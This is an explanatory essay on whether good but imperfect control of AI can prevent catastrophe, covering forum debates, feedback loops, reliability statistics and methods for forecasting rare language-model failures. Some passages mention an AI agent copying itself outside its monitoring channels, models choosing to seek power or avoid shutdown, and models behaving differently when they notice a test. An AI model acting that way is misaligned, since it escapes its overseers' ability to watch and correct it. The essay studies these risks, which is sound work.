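# Whether a well-controlled but imperfect AI system can be trusted to avoid catastrophe as it grows more complex

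## The dispute and what each side claims

Engineers control aircraft, power stations and telephone networks well but never perfectly. Sensors drift, mechanics forget things and software ships with bugs, yet most of these systems run for years without a disaster. Writers in AI safety, the field that studies how artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how people might prevent it, disagree about how reassuring that record is. They dispute whether good but imperfect control of an AI system gives any reason to expect it to avoid catastrophe as it grows more complex and its surroundings keep changing.

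Some writers say that a well-controlled but imperfect AI system cannot be trusted to avoid catastrophe as it grows more complex, because a single unforeseen combination of events could be enough to cause one. Others answer that people find and correct errors until failure is rare enough to accept, as they did in aviation. The two sides often fail to address each other's arguments because they mean different things by "control" and "failure", and because the sceptics tend to defend three claims of very different strength as if they were one.

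### The exchange of 2024

A short version of the dispute took place in 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish and argue. Will Petillo, who runs welcome meetings for the campaign group PauseAI, had posted an essay there called *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* The essay asks whether alignment, the effort to build AI whose goals agree with human ones, would be enough even if it succeeded. It summarises substrate-needs convergence, the theory that selection would push self-sustaining AI towards conditions that people cannot survive. Petillo did not vouch for the theory, but he thought it plausible enough to deserve an answer. Most of the argument was about the premise that a superintelligence, an AI powerful enough to shape world events and maintain itself, would need more control over its own parts than any system can have.

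A commenter disputed that premise, granting that some error is nearly inevitable but arguing that small errors need not compound until the whole system stops working as it should. People are flawed, the commenter argued, yet they operate many systems with very low failure rates. They can run a system well below its limits and add backups so that errors cancel out. The commenter added that designing such protections takes intelligence, so a superintelligence should find control easier than people do. Petillo agreed that if the premise is false, the conclusion fails too.

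If a computer gives a wrong answer once in a thousand times, adding two identical backups and acting on the majority answer reduces the error rate to about three in a million, an improvement of more than three hundred times. The majority is wrong only when at least two computers are wrong together, which has probability 3p² − 2p³, where p is each computer's chance of being wrong. This calculation assumes that the computers fail independently.

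A critic had made a bolder version of the same point in 2023, in the discussion of *The Control Problem*, an earlier essay on the same theory. The critic argued that a well-designed AI could carry enough error-correcting code that its copies would be corrupted approximately zero times before the heat death of the universe. The reply was based on the loop from an AI's actions, through the world, and back to its observations. This is a fair objection. An error-correcting code can restore a flipped bit because the designers built in a way to tell what the bit should have been, and nobody has anything comparable for the state of an economy.

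Remmelt Ellen, who had helped edit Petillo's essay, gave the 2024 commenter a similar answer. Ellen agreed that engineers make very complicated systems work with very low failure rates, but doubted whether this carries over to machinery that learns and maintains itself. Backups work well in aeronautics, where the code stays the same from one hour to the next. Their value is less clear when the software keeps changing in response to new inputs and the hardware is changing too. Ellen added that if any process keeps favouring harmful errors, somebody or something must detect and correct them comprehensively and fast enough.

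Part of this reply conveyed the reasoning of Forrest Landry, who developed much of the theory. Landry said that control procedures work most of the time for most kinds of problem, and that adding intelligence usually makes them work better, but that this doesn't mean they will work well enough in every circumstance, every time. Landry's example was the door plug that blew out of a Boeing 737 Max in flight in January 2024. The more general argument was that a model for controlling the world has to be simpler than the world and may leave out the thing that matters.

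Petillo came to think that the crux of the dispute was probably that the two sides had different failures in mind. He said so in a comment collected in *All of WillPetillo's Comments + Replies* and pointed to his new essay, *Lenses of Control*, where he called it dangerous to assume that a system under good but imperfect control will not fail catastrophically.

### Control as a loop

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the writing on losing control of AI never defines control. They define it as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals", whose achievement is not certain, and then reliably achieve them. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a range of such states. A person, company or government can set a goal and use a system to reach it. Controlling a machine then means being able to keep its behaviour and effects within chosen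 limits, through a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.

A household thermostat is a simple example of a feedback loop. If the householder sets it to 20 degrees, it repeatedly measures the air temperature, switching the boiler on below 19.5 degrees and off above 20.5. The control is imperfect because the room is almost never at exactly 20 degrees, but this hardly matters because the thermostat counteracts each departure from the setting.

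Whether small errors compound depends on whether the control loop shrinks or enlarges them. Suppose a controller for a house's temperature removes four fifths of any error on each pass round the loop, while draughts and sunshine add 0.2 degrees. If the present error is *e*, the next is 0.2*e* + 0.2, and the error settles at 0.25 degrees. Now suppose the correction arrives so late that it enlarges the error by a tenth. With the same disturbance, the next error is 1.1*e* + 0.2, which passes 230 degrees after fifty rounds, though in a real house something else would fail first. So the commenter was right that small errors need not compound, and the sceptics are right that they sometimes do, but calling a system "complex" or "well engineered" is not enough to establish which will happen.

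The loop can break at any of its steps. A thermostat on a sunny wall senses the wrong temperature, one with a corrupted program decides wrongly, and one with a broken relay cannot intervene. Chin and colleagues add three requirements that a working loop does not guarantee. The householder must be able to change the goal when circumstances change. The system must have enough capacity to deal with the disturbances it meets, which cyberneticists call requisite variety. A small boiler will not keep the house warm on a very cold night, however accurate the thermostat is. Finally, the parts must not work against each other. If the heating is set to 22 degrees and the air conditioning to 18 in the same room, both loops can work perfectly and still burn energy all day without either reaching its setting.

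The same steps describe people overseeing an AI system. *Engineering a Safer World* gives the example of an AI agent that copies itself to places outside the usual monitoring channels, so its overseers can no longer sense what it is doing. A regulator may sense well but lack the capacity to analyse the information, or may give way to lobbying. But control also exists at several levels, as Chin and colleagues stress, and losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it higher up. A householder whose thermostat fails can still open a window or call a plumber. Much of the optimists' confidence depends on similar higher-level control being available when lower-level control of an AI system fails.

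### Reliability and what it depends on

Reliability is how consistently a system does what it should, not how much it can do. A pocket calculator is very reliable but can do very little. Engineers express reliability as a failure rate, the chance of failure per unit of use, such as an hour, a mile or a task. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* gives a rate for commercial aviation of about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. The number of accidents also depends on exposure, the total amount of use. At a fixed rate, ten times as many flights bring ten times as many accidents.

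A failure rate also applies to a particular operating environment, meaning the range of situations a system meets in use and how often it meets each one. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* comes from a physicist who worked alongside engineers building guidance systems for nuclear missiles and electronics for the sun's corona. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) Those environments are exotic, but engineers can describe much of them in advance. In the discussion of the same post, the physicist was willing to believe that a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could do a specific thing in a specific situation with 99.99% reliability, but pointed out that such models sometimes behave erratically in weird situations. Both can be true of the same model, because the 99.99% figure covers the situations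 somebody had in mind, which don't include a user trying to trick the model.

A system's complexity is the number of its parts and of the ways they can affect one another. It grows faster than the number of parts alone. Ten parts make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, and if any group of parts might interact, a hundred parts allow about 10³⁰ groups. Ellen relied on this kind of growth in her reply. The raw count overstates the danger, since designers put much of their effort into preventing most parts from affecting each other. A fault in a seat-back screen, for example, should not be able to affect the rudder. Without such barriers, separate faults can combine in ways nobody predicted. Tight coupling, in which a disturbance in one part reaches others before anyone can step in, makes this worse. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* explains that loosely coupled systems can absorb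 failures or unplanned behaviour without losing their stability.

In this dispute, a catastrophic failure is one that does harm so large or lasting that people cannot repair it and learn from it in the ordinary way. An airliner crash is terrible but does not qualify, because investigators can recover the flight recorders, find the cause and change the rest of the fleet. Ellen had human extinction in mind, which would leave no one to investigate. Lesser cases would also count, such as an epidemic that kills a large part of the population before anyone has traced its source.

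### Two senses of control

*Lenses of Control* distinguishes between two kinds of control, meeting a chosen goal and managing wider effects that nobody planned. Petillo's example is jet aircraft. For carrying people to Singapore, jets are about as well controlled as anything people have ever built. But cheap jet travel has also changed the world in ways that no designer or pilot chose. Exhaust warms the atmosphere, and an infection can cross an ocean overnight. Cockpit instruments don't measure these effects, and flying the plane well doesn't correct them. Similarly, a thermostat can hold a house at exactly 20 degrees while a cracked boiler fills the bedrooms with carbon monoxide.

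One of Petillo's readers suspected that the dispute came from defining control too strictly. By a strict enough definition, the reader argued, nobody controls even where a chair sits in their own room, since a burglar may be moving it right now. Petillo accepted an ordinary dictionary definition, a mechanism for regulating or guiding the operation of a machine, and conceded that an AI-powered "HelperBot" could place chairs with reasonable precision and a reasonably low failure rate. He worries about what happens when the robot has to learn a new skill, which changes the robot, or when it invents a better chair and releases it into the economy, which changes its environment. *The Robot, the Puppet Master, and the Psychohistorian*, his next essay in the series, describes the underlying idea as the importance of understanding a system in the context of its environment.

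This weakens the appeal to low failure rates. Airline accident records are evidence about whether flights reach their destinations, but they provide very little evidence about flights' effect on the climate. Still, the line between the two senses moves, because once people notice a side effect, they can make reducing it a goal. Nobody planned for aircraft noise, but many airports now have a control loop for it, with noise limits, microphones and night curfews. The hard cases are effects that nobody has noticed yet and those that arrive faster than institutions can respond.

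### Three claims that the dispute runs together

The sceptics' mildest claim, called the possibility claim here, is that good control does not logically exclude catastrophe. It is true, and the example of the warm house full of carbon monoxide is enough to prove it. Landry's remark that control usually works, though not in every circumstance, supports this claim and nothing stronger. The claim is also compatible with everything the commenter said about very low failure rates, because a low rate is not zero. But it holds equally for bridges, vaccines and governments, so on its own it gives no reason to treat AI differently from them.

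The assurance claim is that nobody can show that good control is good enough. It concerns the evidence available to people, so it could be true even of a perfectly safe system. The relevant factors are the amount of failure-free use compared with future exposure, how closely the tests resemble the operating environment, and whether a single cause could make all the safeguards fail. Landry's point about models also applies, because a factor missing from the model will usually be missing from the tests. To refute the claim for a particular system, someone would have to produce a usefully low upper limit on its rate of catastrophic failure and defend the assumptions behind that limit.

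The inevitability claim is that control must eventually fail. Past disasters can't prove this, and years without a catastrophe can't disprove it unless "eventually" has a date. The claim depends on a mechanism that keeps the risk from falling. If the chance of catastrophe stays at 0.1% every year, the cumulative risk reaches 50% after about 693 years and approaches certainty in the long run. If the chance is 1% in the first year and halves each year after that, the total risk over all future time stays below 2%, even though control is imperfect every year in both cases. One reader of Petillo's essay objected that everything possible happens in infinite time, so only the timescale matters. Petillo replied that the theory does not rely on infinite time, and Landry spoke of the next few hundred years, which at least gives the claim a date.

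Petillo has also expressed the mechanism as a formula, y = xᵃ − xᵇ, where x is the AI's capability and y is its effect on the world, with positive values being good. The exponent *a* is the rate at which the control system's power grows with capability, and *b* is the rate at which the amount needing control grows. If *a* = 1 and *b* = 1.5, an AI of capability 4 has an effect of 4 − 8 = −4, and one of capability 9 has an effect of 9 − 27 = −18. If the exponents are swapped, both effects are positive. The formula doesn't establish which exponent is larger, and Petillo admitted that he was not sure what a proof would look like. But it turns a philosophical dispute into a question about growth rates, which measurements of real systems could help answer.

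The commenter also makes an empirical claim, that people can find and correct errors until failure is rare enough. This contradicts the assurance and inevitability claims but is compatible with the possibility claim. It is incomplete, however, until "rare enough" is defined. At a failure rate of one in a million, a billion tasks produce about a thousand failures. A company can tolerate those failures if each is a misfiled invoice, but nobody can tolerate them if even one might be an engineered pathogen. The definition therefore has to specify the kind of harm, the operating environment, the amount of use, and the highest acceptable chance of that harm over all of that use.

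Judging whether alignment is enough may also require comparing the risks with and without the AI system. Another participant in the thread argued that almost nothing people build can prevent every serious harm its own existence might cause, so the same demand on AI is trivial. The participant said that if humanity would die out in 50 years without aligned AI and in a trillion years with it, then alignment is enough in the sense that counts. Landry rejected the comparison, arguing that a superintelligence adds a danger of its own, which grows with its power. The comparison is a sensible way to judge an actual system, provided that whoever uses it estimates both risks. The risk of going without the system is easy to exaggerate, particularly for the people who want to build it.

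## Deciding how rare failure must be and what tests can show

Whoever judges an AI system first has to decide what chance of catastrophic failure to accept, and over what period. The period matters because a 1% chance every year compounds to about 63% over a century, far more than a 1% chance over the system's whole life.

### Adding up the failure rate

Reliability engineers connect the rate to the period with a short formula. If H is the failure rate summed over all the time from the start to time T, then

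chance of surviving to time T = exp(−H)

This follows from splitting the time into steps so short that the chance of failure in each one, *h*, is tiny. The chance of getting through one step is 1 − *h*, which is almost exactly exp(−*h*). Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the chance of getting through every step is about exp(−H), where H is the sum of the *h* values. When H is small, the overall chance of failure is roughly H.

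At the constant 0.1% a year used earlier, H is 0.1 over a century, so the chance of at least one failure is about 10%. Over a millennium, H is 1 and the chance is about 63%.

Now suppose the rate starts ten times higher, at 1% a year, but halves every five years because people keep finding and removing faults. However long the system runs, H never exceeds 0.01 × 5 / ln 2, or about 0.072, so the chance that it ever fails is about 7%.

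A third system has a failure rate of 0.01/(1 + *t*) after *t* years. The rate also starts at 1% a year, but falls to 0.1% after nine years and 0.01% after 99. Here H is 0.01 × ln(1 + T), which has no upper limit, so failure is certain eventually. But the logarithm grows so slowly that the chance of failure in the first 1,000 years is only about 7%, and it takes about 10³⁰ years to reach one half.

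| Failure rate | Chance of failure in 100 years | In 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year, constant | 9.5% | 63% | 100% |
| 1% a year, halving every five years | 7.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 0.01/(1 + *t*) a year | 4.5% | 6.7% | 100% |

The system whose rate falls as 0.01/(1 + *t*) will eventually fail and the one whose rate keeps halving probably won't, yet the first system is safer for about 1,350 years. "Will fail eventually" is therefore a different claim from "will fail on a timescale that matters", and a proof of the former would be of little use to someone deciding about the next century. To support Landry's figure of a few hundred years, a sceptic has to argue that H becomes large within that time.

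Optimists also have to justify their assumption about the failure rate, because nothing guarantees that it will fall. A system might start with a failure rate of 0.01% a year, a hundredth of the starting rate in the example where the rate halves. If its rate doubles every five years as it grows more complex, it has a 52% chance of failing within 50 years.

The formula also converts an acceptable chance of catastrophe into a limit on H. If the acceptable chance is 1% over a century, H can be at most about 0.01 for the whole century, or 0.01% a year on average. If the first year of use accounts for half of that total, the other 99 years together can add only the other half.

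### Aviation's one in a billion

The best-known target of this kind comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives the current version in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). A "catastrophic" failure here kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, which is far less severe than a catastrophe from which nobody can recover or learn. Each such failure must be "extremely improbable", meaning a chance of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. Less severe failures have looser limits, such as one in 100,000 for those that cause physical distress and possibly injuries.

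British regulators worked out the figure for Concorde in the 1960s. They took the chance of a severe accident to be about one in a million flight hours and estimated that roughly a tenth of those accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems. They therefore wanted the systems to cause no more than one accident in ten million hours. Analysing every hazard to check that total proved impractical, so they assumed the systems could cause a catastrophe in at most a hundred ways and gave each an equal share of the total, one in a billion hours.

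The one-in-a-billion limit applies to each way of failing, so the aircraft as a whole may fail more often. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, estimate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of experiencing one particular failure of this kind over 30 years. If all hundred ways of failing were exactly at the limit, we would expect about ten crashes in that fleet over the same period. That is just about tolerable for air crashes, but it would be an absurd standard for a failure that could happen only once.

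Aviation regulators don't rely on calculated probabilities alone. They also require that no single failure can bring down an aircraft, however unlikely that failure is calculated to be. The FAA adds that meeting the one-in-a-billion limit by calculation is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

Instead of testing a whole aircraft for a billion hours, engineers measure how often individual parts wear out or break, then calculate how rarely several would fail together. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This works for hardware, but software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, and the rate of such mistakes is much harder to measure. Littlewood and Strigini found that the certification guidelines for airliner software therefore set no numerical limit on errors. They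 summarized the official position as "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted".

AI developers can reason in the same order as the regulators even if they reject the number. The regulators began with the total harm they would tolerate and divided it among its possible causes. They also had to choose a unit of exposure, a choice that needs care. Flight-control software is most likely to fail dangerously at take-off and landing, so Littlewood and Strigini suggest a rate per flight. For a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system, which is idle most of the time, they suggest the probability that it fails when needed. By the same logic, a developer might judge an AI agent by its failures per task and the monitor watching it by the share of dangerous actions it misses.

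### What a clean record proves

The obvious way to check whether a system meets the target is to run it many times and see whether it fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. A system with a higher failure rate than that would fail at least once in more than 95% of tests of *n* runs. So if a system has no failures in *n* runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

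A thousand trials without a failure therefore rule out failure rates above about 3 in 1,000, and one failure in a thousand trials raises that bound to about 4.7 in 1,000. To show that the failure rate is below one in a billion per hour, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years.

Whatever units the rule is applied in, a developer needs about 300 failure-free years at the same volume of use to show with 95% confidence that the chance of failure over the next year is below 1%. Showing that it is below 10% takes about 28 years. No company can collect that much evidence from ordinary operation before it has to decide whether to trust the system.

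Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a similar calculation for flight software at NASA. They took a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. With one copy running, the expected wait for the first failure would be 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies it would still be 114 years, and one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

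They then examined two possible shortcuts. The first was to use models of reliability growth, which predict a program's failure rate from the faults already removed, but these saved far too little time. The second was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, that is roughly one failure per hundred million hours, and nobody has to measure so low a rate directly.

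But testers can confirm the independence only by running the test they hoped to avoid. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in ten million. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Engineers who took this as evidence of independence would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer should believe about software that has run without failing. If the observer starts with no idea of the failure rate and the software has run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). The chance of another *t* hours is therefore 50%, so the observer needs to have seen a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of a billion more. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of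 9,000 more is only 10%.

Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that how to represent having "no idea" is debatable, but no reasonable choice closes a gap of several orders of magnitude. The calculation is also optimistic in some respects, because it assumes that the failure rate is constant and that the test resembles the operating environment, which is often untrue when new people start using the software.

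The same arithmetic applies to cars. Americans suffer about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. If the fleet had fatal crashes at about the human rate, estimating its rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

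Injuries are far easier to study than deaths, because human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a lower rate. Safety testing in general gives good evidence about common harms but almost none about the rare ones that people fear most. Extrapolating from common harms to rare ones requires some reason to think that they have the same causes.

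RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concluded that people might not be able to measure the cars' safety accurately until many were on the roads. Ten thousand cars would cover the 275 million miles in about six weeks, but they would expose the public to the risk being measured in the meantime.

### Running more tests, faster

Butler and Finelli allowed that testing could do better in one case, when a system works slowly in real life but testers can run it quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. They thought this would help little with aircraft, whose flight computers handle ten or more inputs a second.

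Some AI systems are closer to the exception, because developers can run many copies at once and concentrate on the situations that matter. Suppose a model handles a billion tasks a day and its owner will accept a 1% chance of catastrophe a year. The owner needs a failure rate below about 3 in 100 trillion tasks, and would have to see 110 trillion tasks without a failure to show it. But if only one task in a million gives the model any opportunity to do catastrophic harm, only about 365,000 tasks a year matter. The owner would then need 110 million clean tests of such tasks, a large but not impossible number to simulate.

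That saving depends on somebody identifying the dangerous tasks in advance. If they overlook a kind of task, 110 million successes on other kinds provide no evidence about it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their argument after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and accepted that cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests feasible. They thought other doubts then became more important, such as whether the test setup and the method for recognising a wrong answer were completely trustworthy. The doubt about recognising wrong answers is serious for AI. A checker can quickly tell whether a flight computer held its altitude, but may not notice a weakness concealed in a long piece of working software.

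The number of tests can also mislead. A thousand slight rewordings of one request are not a thousand independent trials, because a model that handles one of them safely will probably handle the others safely too. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests* and its companion papers on software assessment examine what testers can still claim if the results are correlated.

### Adding what people knew beforehand

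Before an airliner enters service, engineers know not only how many hours it has flown but also how it was designed, how similar aircraft performed and what their analyses found. With Bayesian statistics, an assessor can use this additional knowledge to state a belief about the failure rate in advance, then update it with the test results.

The danger is that the conclusion can depend almost entirely on what the observer believed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who wants to conclude that software has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. The observer must have more or less believed this already. In a simple version of their model, the observer must start out believing that the software has an even chance of running for 999,000 hours.

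They then asked where such a strong belief could come from, and found the usual sources inadequate. If a developer's last *n* products all met the standard, an observer with no other information should put the chance that the next one will at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes that is 11 in 12, which leaves an 8% chance of a bad product, and this assumes that the new product is like the old ones. A mathematical proof can establish much more, but it covers only a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may leave something out. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but in their view not nearly enough.

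Conservative Bayesian inference, introduced by Bishop and colleagues, tries to use prior knowledge without letting it unduly influence the result. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes the practical difficulty that the method addresses, which is that assessors struggle to put everything they believe, and nothing more, into a full probability distribution. Instead, they state only the few beliefs they can defend, and the method reports the most pessimistic result from all the distributions compatible with those beliefs.

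Suppose an assessor wants 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below one in a billion per hour. Good engineering evidence supports a 90% belief that the system has no fault capable of causing this failure. The assessor can defend nothing about the other 10%, so the method puts all of it on failure rates just above the limit, which are the hardest for a test to rule out. After *n* clean hours, the confidence is

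0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 exp(−*n*/10⁹))

which reaches 95% at about 750 million hours. The prior evidence has cut the test to a quarter of what the rule of three demands, but it would still take 85,000 years. With an initial belief of 50% instead of 90%, the requirement is 2.9 billion hours, so there is hardly any saving.

The form of the belief matters too. An assessor who can say only that the failure rate is 90% likely to be below the limit gains nothing from any amount of testing, because in the worst case the rate is either just below the limit or just above it, and a clean record can't distinguish the two. No sensible person holds such a strange belief, so the method does throw away real knowledge. Assessors can fix this by stating what they know and defending it, which a safety assessment should make them do anyway.

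*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) recounts earlier uses of the method, including a study of driverless cars that identified circumstances in which road testing could not demonstrate the required safety at all. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extended the method to what operators usually want to know, the worst-case chance that the software will run without failure in future. The basic limit on what tests can show remains. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, a researcher who had reworked the driverless-car problem in this way wrote that strong claims are still hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on how much confidence people could justify beforehand.

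### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Another way around the limit is to get more information from each test. A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close a system came to failing. That information is especially useful for language models, because their answers vary at random and a model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times may comply on the thousandth.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, built a forecasting method on this idea. For each test query, they measured the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer would show a particular bad behaviour. They then tracked how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of queries, and extended the trend to the much larger number a model would receive in use.

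Suppose testers try 1,000 queries and never see a failure. The query at the top 1% mark has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the one at the top 0.1% mark has 10⁻⁶. Making the query ten times rarer has multiplied the size of the exponent by three quarters, from 8 to 6. If the pattern continues, the size of the exponent will fall to about 4.5 for the worst query in 10,000 and about 3.4 for the worst in 100,000. At 3.4, the query would produce roughly one bad answer in every 2,400 attempts.

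Jones and colleagues converted each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and fitted a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of how rare they were. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, gave them reason to expect a line. It predicts that the top end of many distributions will take one of a few standard shapes, one of which gives a straight line on that scale.

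They tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. From 900 queries they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter most because they may lead a developer to release something dangerous.

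The method also predicted fairly well when a model would choose to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. But the tests used multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers may not match what it does when it can act freely.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer across all queries, which can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. A million queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, give an H of 1 and so a 63% chance of at least one failure. Small risks add up over queries in the same way as they do over years.

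This is an improvement on waiting for failures, but it falls well short of what is needed to judge catastrophic risk. Accuracy within a factor of ten is good for a forecast but too loose for a safety margin. The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, whereas a popular model may answer billions of queries a day. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source, so the experiment did not include people changing their tactics after learning what the model refuses.

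### How the forecasts have held up

The most informative later test, in Schwarzer and Niekum's *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), revealed a serious weakness in the forecast. They used toxic prompts written by real users and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from very small ones to one with 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest such chance among about 2,000 others. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the second set was only eight times as large.

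They traced part of the error to luck in which queries happen to be in the test, which usually makes the forecast too high, the safer direction. Another part comes from the true trend bending away from a straight line. The worst errors occur when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacked. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none of them, so a line fitted to the test results won't account for the hundred or so that appear in ten billion prompts in use.

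This is a measured example of something close to Landry's argument that a model for controlling the world may leave out the important thing. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a system's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, a better forecasting formula can't fix the problem. So they trained the AI to make its failures on common inputs predict its failures on rare ones. This reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model had to protect a password, but the typical improvement on the toxic prompts was only about threefold. The idea is promising and shows that engineers can design for testability as well as for safety, but training can only prepare a system for rare inputs that somebody has thought to include.

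*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a more favourable result, in which risk estimates from 30% of a set of harmful queries reliably forecast the risk for the other 70%. But the test was easy, because the 7,725 queries consisted of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, so a random split would put versions of nearly every request in both groups. The forecast also had to cover only slightly more than twice as many queries as it was based on.

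Other researchers try to measure rare failures instead of forecasting them. In importance sampling, testers use inputs likely to cause failures more often than they occur in real life, then adjust the measured failure rate to account for the difference. If they make a risky kind of input a million times more common and see failures in 3 of 1,000 tests, the true rate of failures from that kind of input is about 3 in a billion. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, found that importance sampling beat extrapolation on small language models, and that both beat plain random testing.

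But a search for failures can miss the rarest ones. For outputs with probabilities down to about one in a billion, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found that importance sampling often discovers no triggering input and estimates the risk as zero. It proposes breaking the rare event into a series of less rare steps. If each of four steps has a 1% chance of following from the one before, testers can estimate each step's probability from a few thousand trials and multiply the four probabilities to get one in 100 million.

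Even a good estimate of a failure rate applies only to a particular model and mix of inputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often twelve models, including two frontier models, would consume computing resources to a severe degree, and the estimates varied substantially with the model and the set of prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* chooses inputs by imitating real use instead of relying on handcrafted tests. This also makes it harder for a model to notice that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI presents this method as a way to predict ordinary rates of misbehaviour, and still considers traditional stress tests crucial for the rarest and worst cases.

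### Asking less of any one part

On the assurance claim, the sceptics are right that testing a finished system from the outside can't show that catastrophic failure is as rare as once in a billion hours, except where the dangerous situations are few, known in advance and quick to simulate. That doesn't mean the failure rate is high. The Bell telephone network's switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes out of service a year for a long time, though nobody could have proved in advance that they would.

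Littlewood and Strigini objected when other writers said they had set a fixed limit on software reliability, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The reliability that anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence. A reactor's protection system may need only a few lines of code, which can be analyzed in ways that a large air traffic control network cannot. A language model with billions of learned parameters is even less promising for such analysis.

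Their practical advice in 1993 was to design systems so that no complex software has to be that reliable. British nuclear guidelines did this by barring assessors from assuming, whatever the evidence, that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety had to come from separate mechanisms, which might fail at the same time as the software. But by 2011, Littlewood and Strigini reported, the protection system of a proposed British reactor had a requirement of one failure in a billion demands. They said this was a hundred times stricter than the requirement for a reactor twenty years earlier, without matching progress in showing that anyone could meet it.

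Another option is to openly accept a weaker requirement, at least while a system is new. Littlewood and Strigini thought this could be reasonable, provided that people debate it as a social and political choice about acceptable risk and don't overstate the technical evidence to claim that the system meets the stricter requirement.

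## When learning from failures is enough

The optimists' best argument is that operators can run a system without first proving it safe, find out how it fails and remove each fault as it appears. Engineers call the resulting fall in the failure rate "reliability growth". A mathematical theory of it gives an idea of how much improvement to expect and how long it takes.

### How much fixing faults can achieve

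*A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) derives a limit on how unreliable a program can still be after a given amount of use. Calculating this limit requires only an estimate of how many faults the program had at the start, not a record of past failures.

Suppose a fault causes failures at a rate of *r* per hour, and programmers remove it the first time it does so. The chance that it is still there after *t* hours is exp(−*rt*), so its average contribution to the program's failure rate at that time is

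*r* exp(−*rt*)

A fault with a high rate has probably gone by then, and a fault with a low rate hardly matters. The worst rate lies in between. The derivative with respect to *r* is (1 − *rt*) exp(−*rt*), which is zero when *r* = 1/*t*. Putting that rate back into the formula gives 1/(*et*), where *e* is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more than this on average, so a program that began with *N* faults has an expected failure rate of at most

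*N*/(*et*)

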